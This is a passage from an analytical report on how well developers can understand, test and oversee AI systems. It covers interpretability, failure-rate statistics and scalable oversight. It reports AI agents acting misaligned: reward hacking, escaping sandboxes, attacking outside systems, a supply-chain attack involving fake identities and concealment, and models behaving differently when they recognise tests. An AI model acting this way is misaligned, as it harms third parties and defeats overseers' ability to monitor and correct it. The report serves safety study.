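| *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* | Agreement has a communication cost that computing power cannot remove | Groups with very many objectives or participants | Both, as a cost and not a barrier |
| Ball and colleagues | Efficient filters cannot recognise some harmful prompts and answers | Specially constructed models, under cryptographic assumptions | Both, if filters are the only safeguard |

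## How well developers understand the systems they build

Developers can examine the inside of a model, which an outside filter cannot do. Every weight is on the company's own computers, and its staff can record each number the model calculates on the way to an answer. This record is more complete than any neuroscientists can get from a living brain, but it is hard to find out what the numbers mean. In April 2025 Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chooses one word over another. He called this ignorance "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

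### What developers say about their own understanding

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. In his essay, Amodei says he would bet strongly on it becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI within five to ten years, which means between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those dates, the diagnostic tool would arrive at least three years after the systems that need it. Anthropic set itself an earlier goal, for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

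Statements from September 2026 are more urgent. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic. Hubinger wrote on 1 September that checking models for misalignment was "starting to get really hard" and that keeping up would take new techniques, such as those based on interpretability. Five days later OpenAI published *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by its chief scientist with a section headed "Intellect we don't fully understand". According to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI 'An Alien Mind'* (The AI Downside, 2026), Pachocki compares the study of these models to neuroscience. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside a model, but its overall behaviour "evades a description we can fully understand".

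OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write out before they answer, and Pachocki also admitted that the reliability of this method is "progressively diminishing". In a passage reproduced in Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary, also titled *An Alien Mind*, he wrote that it is getting harder to tell how capable the systems are, because they surpass people on some abilities and not others. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, describes models that may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor.

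Later that month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei warned that AI's growing role in building its successors "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". In a calmer sequel in November, he writes that developers can never reduce the risks to zero, but that the right choices can make them "very small". In this report's terms, he considers full control unattainable and hopes for near-complete control.

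Company leaders have mixed motives for saying they don't fully understand their systems. A product too clever for its makers to understand sounds impressive, and a firm that wants rules for its whole industry has reason to stress the danger. But the admission is awkward for companies that sell agents to work unsupervised, and rivals who agree on little else also make it. Because these motives are mixed, the tools themselves are better evidence than the leaders' statements.

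### From neurons to features

Researchers call a network's calculating units neurons, by analogy with the brain. For each piece of text the model processes, a neuron produces a number called its activation. The obvious way to find out what a neuron does is to collect the texts or pictures that give it a high activation and look for what they have in common. This worked fairly well on the image-recognition networks researchers studied between 2014 and 2020. In Amodei's example, a neuron responds to cars partly because it receives signals from wheel-detecting neurons when wheels appear beneath the car's body.

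Language models were much harder to explain. In May 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to try to explain all 307,200 neurons of the largest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019. GPT-4 received short texts marked with one neuron's activations and wrote a brief explanation of what the neuron responded to. It then predicted the neuron's activations on other texts from the explanation alone. OpenAI scored each explanation by how closely the predictions followed the real activations, with 1 for a perfect match. About 1,000 neurons, or 0.3 per cent, got an explanation that scored 0.8 or more.

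Most neurons are hard to interpret individually because each one responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a pattern of activations. For example, a network with two neurons could represent three concepts, with "dog" as the activations (1, 0), "tax" as (0, 1) and "violin" as (1, 1). Someone who studied only the first neuron would see it respond to both dogs and violins, which have no apparent connection. A text about a dog and a tax would also produce (1, 1), so the network would confuse it with a text about a violin, but few texts are about both dogs and taxes. Real models have many thousands of neurons in each layer, which allows an enormous number of patterns that hardly interfere with one another.

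Around 2023 several groups found that they could partly undo the mixing with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second, smaller network that they train on the first one's activations. Let *x* be the list of activations of *n* neurons at one point in a text. The autoencoder turns it into a much longer list *f* of *m* feature strengths, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list:

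*f* = ReLU(*W*<sub>1</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>1</sub>),  *x̂* = *W*<sub>2</sub>*f* + *b*<sub>2</sub>.

Training adjusts *W*<sub>1</sub>, *W*<sub>2</sub>, *b*<sub>1</sub> and *b*<sub>2</sub> to make this quantity as small as possible:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub> + … + *f*<sub>*m*</sub>).

The squared term measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the real ones. The sum penalizes the use of features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because of this penalty, the autoencoder learns to represent (1, 1) with the violin feature alone instead of the dog and tax features together. Each learned feature is a direction in the space of activations. Researchers, or another AI working for them, read the texts on which a feature is strongest and give it a name.

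Many of the names are surprisingly specific. Amodei mentions a feature for hedging or hesitating, literally or figuratively, and one for "genres of music that express discontent". He says that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. The 30 million figure is generous. Anthropic's technical paper from May 2024 reported that about 65% of the 34 million features in its largest autoencoder never became active in a sample of ten million pieces of text, which leaves about 12 million.

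### Tracing a circuit and testing it

A list of features shows which concepts are present while a model works, but not what the model does with them. To learn that, researchers trace circuits, the chains by which some features activate others. In the method Anthropic published in March 2025, they train a stand-in for the model, in which features replace most of the neurons. They run the stand-in on one prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later feature and to the final word. Then they discard the small contributions and diagram the rest.

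Amodei gives the example of a model answering "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" produces "Austin". So the model reaches the answer in two steps rather than having memorised it.

A diagram like this is still a hypothesis, because features can be active together without one causing the other. Researchers test it by changing a feature's strength in the original model and watching the output. When Anthropic's team replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento", as the diagram predicted. In another test, features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the line of a rhyming couplet that would end with that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. In the best-known intervention, from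 2024, Anthropic strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the resulting version of Claude brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Such experiments are good evidence that a feature matters but weaker evidence that the diagram is complete, since a model may have several routes to the same answer and the researchers may have interrupted only one. A strong intervention can also push the model into a state that never occurs in ordinary use.

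One of the same team's findings shows why they don't simply ask the model how it works. When Claude added 36 and 59, one path through the network estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had got 95, the model described the standard method of carrying the one, which was plausible but did not match the computation. According to VandeHei and Allen, Google DeepMind is looking for such "discrepancies between a model's communicated reasoning and its internal state".

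### How much the explanations cover

Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2025 that their diagrams of a model's computation gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are from that quarter. Even a prompt of a few dozen words took a person several hours to work through, and the diagrams captured only a fraction of the computation. In a test on a small 18-layer model, the best stand-in for the model gave the same top prediction for the next piece of text as the original roughly half the time.

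In 2024, OpenAI used another method to measure how much the features miss. It trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, then replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions. The model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. The features had therefore left out something that mattered a great deal to GPT-4's performance, and nobody could say what it was. This is a serious gap for control, because an inspector who finds no sign of deception in the part that the features describe has learned little about the rest.

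The most disappointing results came when researchers compared features with simpler tools. To build a *linear probe*, one of the simplest, a researcher collects a model's activations on texts with and without some property, such as harmful intent, and finds the weighted sum that best separates the two groups. In early 2025 Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues compared probes built on autoencoder features with ordinary ones on 113 data sets and found no consistent advantage. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that simple probes detected harmful requests almost perfectly, even on kinds of text absent from their training, while probes built on features did worse. The team cut back its work on autoencoders as a result. A Stanford group's benchmark, *AxBench* (2025), tested ways of steering a model towards a chosen subject. Asking for the subject in the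 prompt worked better than every method that altered the model's internals.

These results count against one technique more than against the whole field, since linear probes also use information from inside the model. They also concern properties that researchers already knew to look for. A probe needs labelled examples, so nobody can build one for a danger that nobody has thought of, whereas an autoencoder produces its features without labels. That may be part of why Google DeepMind released the largest open collection of such tools in December 2025, nine months after its own team reported disappointing results.

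The most encouraging results come from exercises in which teams look for a deliberately hidden flaw. In March 2025 Anthropic trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scores its answers, and to conceal that it did so. Four teams looked for the flaw, and three found it. Amodei reports that some of them used interpretability tools productively. However, the successful teams could also search the model's training data, while the team that failed had neither the data nor the weights, so the exercise is stronger evidence for the value of access than for that of any particular tool. The teams also knew that there was something to find, which made the task easier.

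The blogger Brittney Ball reports in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026) that in September 2026 Amodei still listed interpretability among four kinds of safety work that would benefit from extra time. Hubinger's remark suggests that, with the 2027 goal close, Anthropic's auditors do not yet have a tool that reliably detects most problems.

### From training data to behaviour

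Even if interpretability let developers read a finished model completely, they would still want to know what kind of model a set of training data will produce. At present they find out mostly by training it. Pachocki concedes that there is no satisfactory theory of how AI systems generalise, or extend what they have learned to new situations. He thinks people are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI, according to *RSI真的来了！OpenAI首席科学家：我们已造出异星心智，全人类都要刹车了*, a report on his essay by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

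*Emergent Misalignment*, a February 2025 paper by Jan Betley and colleagues that *Nature* published in revised form in January 2026, demonstrated the problem. The researchers further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of answers containing insecure code, none of which mentioned the security flaws. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or AI. Afterwards the model gave malicious or domineering answers to about 20% of a selected set of ordinary questions, such as praising tyrants or saying that AI should rule people. The original model gave no such answers. The wider misbehaviour also did not appear in a control experiment with equally flawed code, where the user in each example had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The effect evidently depended on what the data implied about whoever was writing the answers, which a programmer looking for bad code would not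 have thought to check.

Before publishing, Betley's team asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and they rated the actual results as highly surprising. In one of the most direct tests so far of whether specialists can predict such results, they predicted poorly.

Researchers did better at explaining the effect once they knew about it. In June 2025 OpenAI applied a sparse autoencoder to models with this problem and found a feature that is otherwise strongest on quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning the feature up in a normal model produced the misbehaviour, and turning it down in an affected model reduced it. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour repaired the model. This is probably the best example so far of interpretability explaining a real alignment problem. That August, Anthropic used similar directions in two small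 open models to predict which data sets would make a model more malicious, flattering or inclined to invent facts. So prediction is possible for a trait that someone has already identified and measured.

Other findings suggest that inspecting the training data will not always help. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on the numbers alone. The copy named owls about 60% of the time when asked for its favourite animal, up from 12%. The transfer worked only between models with the same starting weights, so a person or an unrelated model could not have read the preference in the numbers. Brittney Ball also reports that Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 kinds of task in which it could cheat, and that the model later tried to get round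 its own safeguards during unrelated work.

According to 华尔街见闻, Pachocki describes two ways of teaching a model good behaviour. Developers can reward good behaviour during reinforcement learning, but what the model learns depends on the situations the training covers. They can also rely on the decency a model picks up from human writing, but this tends to weaken when further training pushes hard for results. He illustrates the gap in coverage with an incident from July 2026, in which OpenAI agents working on a coding benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people but ignored nearly every other limit. In written reasoning quoted by VandeHei and Allen, one agent acknowledged that the attack was "outside intended scope" and went on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."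 The outside investigators had so many records to analyse that they had to leave much of the work to AI agents they called "often-unreliable".

In April 2025 Amodei wrote that models' unexpected behaviours had not yet risen to "major levels of concern". By September 2026 he was citing the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down.

### Control without understanding

All this supports the claim that developers understand their systems poorly, but it does not follow that they cannot control them. 虎嗅网's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), an essay on a Chinese technology site whose title means roughly "We must not let Silicon Valley's talk of braking AI scare us", argues that a system can be impossible to interpret and still be under control, because people choose the data, the scoring rule and the training algorithm, and can switch the training off. The essay also accuses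 Pachocki of treating what scientists have not yet learned as unknowable.

People have often used and controlled things before understanding how they worked. They rode horses for thousands of years before anyone knew what a nerve was. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and John Vane worked out its main mechanism in 1971. A reader commenting on *AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies* wrote that the Wright brothers "quickly cracked the control problem" once they had a glider good enough to practise on. They did it ahead of the theory, by making between 700 and 1,000 glides in the autumn of 1902.

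In all these cases, people had a lot of practice with failures they could survive. When a rider falls off, that rider or another can try again. The Wrights flew low over sand, which made crashes less dangerous. Drug companies give a new medicine to a few volunteers, then to hundreds and then to thousands of patients, and stop if too many fall ill. Trial and error reveals a failure only after it happens, so people can rely on it only when they can survive the failures.

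Trials are also a reliable guide only when future conditions resemble them. In the late 1950s thalidomide seemed a very safe sedative. Nobody had properly tested its effects in early pregnancy, and about 10,000 children were born with severe malformations before companies withdrew it. Someone who understood how the drug acts on a developing embryo could have predicted the harm before any case occurred. Near-complete control has to extend to situations that nobody has tested, and understanding is most useful there because an explanation can cover cases that past trials do not.

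A third condition is that the thing being tested must not behave differently because it is being tested. This is easy to overlook because horses and pills always meet it. Current models often show signs of recognising tests, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence about a model than a patient's recovery is about a pill.

Everyday AI meets these conditions reasonably well. People use chatbots billions of times, most errors do little harm, and developers correct the frequent ones by retraining. According to 华尔街见闻, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is clearly better aligned than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI achieved that without a theory of generalisation. The levers that the Chinese essay lists do have an effect. A developer who cannot predict that effect can still try a lever, check the result and try again, as long as a bad result does no lasting damage.

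The reasoning fails for a system that could permanently escape its overseers, since they might get only one trial. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He says that a driver who cannot see the edge should stop the car, and that Amodei proposes only to slow it down. Experience with smaller failures may make developers better at controlling their systems, but it doesn't show them at what point a system could escape.

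Amodei has a partial answer. He thinks today's models are capable enough to misbehave in informative ways but not yet capable enough for the misbehaviour to be catastrophic, and he calls them an "almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, developers can for a time learn from failures that people survive. How useful that time is depends on whether the lessons generalise to much more capable models, and Pachocki says there is no good theory of generalisation.

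Developers can gain from looking inside a model even if they understand only part of it. An engineer can certify a bridge without tracking every atom in the steel, and an overseer mainly needs to know whether a model tends to deceive people or resist correction. If behavioural tests and internal inspections each missed one dangerous model in ten, and their misses were independent, both would miss only one in a hundred. But the misses may not be independent, since both checks could easily miss a model unlike any its developers have seen before.

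## What testing and human supervision can establish

Testers can put a model in the same kind of situation many times and report how often it breaks the rules. This failure rate is the most direct measure of how close people are to complete control of the model, and it is low for the best current models. Whether it is low enough depends on how many runs the testers did and how closely the tests resemble real use.

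### How often agents break the rules

The security company Gray Swan published a wide comparison in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of reward hacking, which here means cheating to complete an ordinary task. According to Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs every variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte item that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

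OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models. Google's models ranged from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8% for the earlier Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6%. This wide spread within one company suggests that cheating depends heavily on how developers build and train each model.

Anthropic tests for something closer to escape by putting a model in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from other systems, after deliberately weakening the seal. It counts the scenarios in which the model uses passwords or files from outside. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) gives a rate of 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2, against 39% for Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched in June. This twelvefold drop in five months is good evidence that developers can reduce a failure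 they have learned to look for, but a 3.1% rate is still far from near-complete control.

Both tests tempt the model, so it should misbehave more often in them than in everyday work. In its account of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported some unwanted behaviours in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. It judged that in these cases the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own.

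A model can also improve on average while getting worse in one kind of situation. OpenAI considered GPT-6 Astra clearly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Astra was more likely than Sol to attack outsiders' software in simulated security exercises (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026).

### The July 2026 incident

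AISI tests models' hacking skills on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. An agent might have to work alone through many steps to find a protected piece of data. In July 2026 AISI ran one such challenge 122 times with seven models. It left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse to see everything the models could do.

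On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. They stopped every run within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that other people will install. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called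 the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

The test conditions made such behaviour more likely. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, as AISI had not thought an explicit prohibition necessary for models with alignment training. In several runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that the task had no legitimate solution. But some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed.

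Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and working accounts that later agents found and used. If they had been independent, the 95% confidence interval would have been about 11% to 35%.

AISI then tested whether Mythos 5 had mistaken real people for characters in an exercise. During a long task, software periodically replaces the record of the agent's work with a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue, with another AI simulating the internet's responses, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

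After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in the experiment frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depends on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models. Still, the experiment is strong evidence against relying on the easiest kind of test, which is to ask a model what would be wrong and assume it will act accordingly. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less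 well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions.

Anthropic had similar incidents. In four cases, involving seven test runs, Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during exercises that a configuration error had connected to the internet. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed this risk because they had never included a security exercise that could not be solved within its limits and contained signs of both simulation and reality. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

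Seven runs among hundreds of millions of transcripts is a far smaller share than 80%, mostly because the two rates have different denominators. A failure rate describes a model in a certain kind of situation, and in this case the kind that nobody had tested turned out to have one of the highest rates.

### What a clean record proves

For the gravest failures, such as an agent escaping for good, testers hope to see none at all. Suppose that every run has the same probability *p* of failing, and that the runs are independent. The chance that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence, statisticians set this chance to 5%:

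(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very nearly −3. With no failures in 10,000 trials, the upper bound is therefore about 3 in 10,000. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the tests cannot establish that. If a system handles 100 million tasks a day, each clean record leaves room for this many failures:

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this still allows |
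|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 a day |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 a day |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 3 a day |
| 36.5 billion (a year of use) | 3 in 36.5 billion | 3 a year |

To show with 95% confidence that the next *N* tasks will bring no more than one failure on average, testers need about 3*N* trials without a failure. Aviation engineers face the same problem, because their usual target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA pointed out in 1993 that testing cannot confirm such a rate for software.

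Even when the failure rate is known and low, at least one failure becomes likely over enough tasks. If *p* is the failure rate per task, the chance of at least one failure in *N* tasks is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. At a rate of 0.01%, that chance is 63% over 10,000 tasks and more than 99% over 50,000. Anthropic gave 0.01% as an upper limit on the rate of unwanted behaviours in Mythos 5.1. Großmann argues from such calculations that near-perfect alignment may not be good enough, because rare failures accumulate at scale and a system that copies itself could multiply a single failure.

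The failure rate that matters most for control is the rate of irreversible failures. Testers can't reasonably wait for such failures to happen, so they have to infer the rate from a record that contains none.

Testers can make the inference stronger by choosing hard cases. Suppose that agents have a real opportunity to escape in only one task in a million, and that testers can reproduce those opportunities. If agents made no escape attempts in 10,000 such tests, the failure rate would be no more than 3 in 10,000 of the dangerous tasks, or 3 in 10 billion of all tasks. At 100 million tasks a day, that allows about one failure a month. This limit is a million times lower than the same number of tests on randomly chosen tasks would give, which is the best reason to deliberately give models opportunities to escape. But the method requires testers to know which situations are dangerous and how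 often they arise, and Anthropic had missed the one that led to its incidents.

### Trials that are not independent

The bound also assumes that each trial adds new evidence. Running one scenario five times gives a better estimate for that scenario but hardly any information about others. If a model got a perfect score on 25 scenarios that testers drew at random from all the kinds of work it might do, it could still cheat in up to 11% of those kinds. Repeating the scenarios would not lower that figure, because the sample would still contain only 25 of them.

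Real failures can also cause further failures. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents solved problems and could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents of this kind rarely cheated when they worked alone, but 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. The habit carried over to new problems where the record held nothing to copy. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

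Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A laboratory that tested its agents one at a time could correctly measure a low rate of cheating and still be badly wrong about how often a team would cheat. The failures would also come in clusters, which are harder to contain than the same number spread evenly over a year.

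### Models that recognise tests

Statisticians can allow for clustering if they know about it, but it is harder to allow for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be being tested. In 96% of cases during AISI's testing, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

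Suppose, as a worst case, that a model suspects a test in 96% of test runs, behaves perfectly whenever it does, and almost never suspects one in real use. Then only 400 of 10,000 clean trials are evidence about real use. The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 400, so 100 million tasks a day could include 750,000 failures. Such a model could misbehave half the time when it didn't suspect a test, and still misbehave in only 2% of test runs.

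Nobody knows how close reality is to this worst case. A model may mention that it could be in a test without behaving any differently. Some models also say they are in a simulation when they are doing real work, and if a model is as suspicious during real work as it is during tests, the tests remain representative.

There is some evidence that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models trained on texts describing evaluation procedures became more likely to refuse harmful requests on safety tests. In the replays of the July incident, Opus 5.5 never attacked. After reading its reasoning, Järviniemi and colleagues thought that its greater awareness that it could be in an alignment test might explain part of the improvement over earlier models. They excluded GPT-6 Astra from this experiment because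 it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

Anthropic's interpretability tools connected test awareness to a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) objects that the company barely estimates how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction. The objection is fair, and it also applies to the sandbox result. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, so part of the fall from 39% to 3.1% may come from better recognition of tests. Anthropic says this suspicion makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

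A model that suspects an alignment test tends to behave well, but one that thinks its surroundings are fake may behave badly because it concludes that an attack will hurt nobody. Mythos 5 repeatedly made this mistake about real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found that its arguments were often poor. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI. They call this motivated reasoning, and recommend that testers take bad behaviour seriously even when the model has correctly said that it is in a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model has recognised the test.

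### Supervising work that people cannot check

People stopped the July attack. A maintainer read the code and rejected it, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in a sealed environment. Human supervision works when someone competent looks at the right thing and can understand it. Agents already produce far more work than people can read. AISI uses another AI to search its test records for cheating and treats the resulting counts as lower bounds because that AI may miss some. As models improve, the work will also become too difficult for people to judge unaided.

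Scalable oversight is the name for methods by which people, helped by AI, supervise systems more capable than themselves. A simple version has one model criticise another's work, so that a person only has to judge the criticism. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, turns this into a contest. Suppose that a person wants to know whether a program of 10,000 lines is safe to run:

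1. Two copies of a capable model take opposite sides. One argues that the program is safe and the other that it is not.
2. The second copy points to a weakness, for example a function that sends passwords to an unknown address.
3. The first copy replies, perhaps by claiming that the function never runs. The second copy names the line that calls it.
4. The argument narrows in this way until it turns on something small enough for the person to check, such as that one line.
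5. The person decides who won. Training rewards the winner, so over many debates both copies learn whatever persuades the judge.

The judge reads only one of the 10,000 lines. Debate relies on the hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie, because a liar has to defend every step and an honest opponent needs to find only one flaw. Theorists have proved guarantees for idealised versions of debate. But real judges may find honest arguments dull or hard to follow, and training could reward rhetoric. This is a serious worry because, in the earlier experiment, human feedback made a system more convincing but not correct more often.

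Experiments give debate moderate support. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues asked judges questions about stories the judges could not read. Two copies of a stronger model, which had the story, argued for different answers and could quote from it. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Weaker AI models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%.

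The debaters' advantage in that experiment was access to a text, not superior intelligence. Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended the test to mathematics, coding and logic. Judges still did better with debate than with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Compared with the judge answering alone, debate clearly helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but gave mixed results on other tasks. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano had already found another problem when people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could build a long argument that contained an error, and the honest debater, though sure there was one, could not find it.

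### Oversight across a gap in skill

None of these experiments shows what happens as the supervised system pulls further ahead. Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues tried to measure that in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (April 2025). They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a system that is trying to get something past it. Each player has an Elo rating, the measure of skill that chess players use. If the overseer's rating in the game is *O* and the system's is *S*, the overseer wins with probability

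*P* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*S* − *O*)/400</sup>).

Engels and colleagues had AI models of different strengths play four games against one another: a debate, a search for malicious code, a war-game, and Mafia, a party game in which players try to identify a hidden killer. They compared each model's rating in a game with its general rating, which came from a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. Players with equal ratings have an even chance of winning, and a player 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven. The researchers model skill at a game as flat while a system is too weak to play it, then rising in a straight line with general ability, then flat again once the system has mastered the game.

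They then analysed nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. The chain holds only if every step succeeds. Adding steps makes each one more likely to succeed, but more of them have to. Suppose a game favours the overseer by 400 points. Overseeing a system 400 points stronger in a single step then succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 76% of the time each, or 58% together. Four steps of 100 points succeed 85% of the time each, but only 52% together. If the game favours neither side, using two steps instead of one lowers the chance of success from 9% to 6%.

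Engels and colleagues calculated that nested oversight of a system 400 points above the overseer in general ability would succeed 51.7% of the time in the debate game, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the search for malicious code, and 9.4% in the war-game. The rates were lower still for stronger systems. Even the debate rate, the highest of the four, is far too low for nested oversight to be the only protection against a catastrophe.

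The calculation is too pessimistic in some ways, because a real overseer could check more than once, inspect the system's internal computations, or limit what the system can access. It is also too optimistic in treating each model that passes a check as trustworthy, which ignores the possibility that two models might cooperate against the people at the bottom of the chain. It treats the steps as independent, but Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so an AI overseer may share the blind spots of the system it checks. The calculation also relies on votes on chatbots' answers, which are a rough guide to intelligence, and nobody knows how many points ahead a superintelligence would be. The percentages are more useful as evidence that oversight weakens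 as the gap in intelligence grows than as forecasts of how often it would fail.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that what an overseer sees matters as well as its skill. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the individual outputs that the model had received during its incident, without the history of the task. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the copy doing the task had been. An overseer may therefore be able to catch a mistake without being cleverer than the system that makes it. Anthropic also found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. However, an AI reviewer that read the records afterwards accepted Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation and would have missed that case. Großmann notes that outside reviewers have found gaps in the monitoring that developers use.

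Catching a failure does not always stop it from spreading if other agents can still see it. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated when the shared record showed them a cheat that an AI reviewer had already rejected.

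## Designs that aim at stronger guarantees

Testers and supervisors look for failures in a system that already exists. Other researchers want to build only systems that they can first prove something about. The undecidability results don't rule this out. Supporters often point to older branches of engineering. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) reports that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. A better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

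### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues use "guaranteed safe AI" to mean any AI system with a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee relies on three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces either a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

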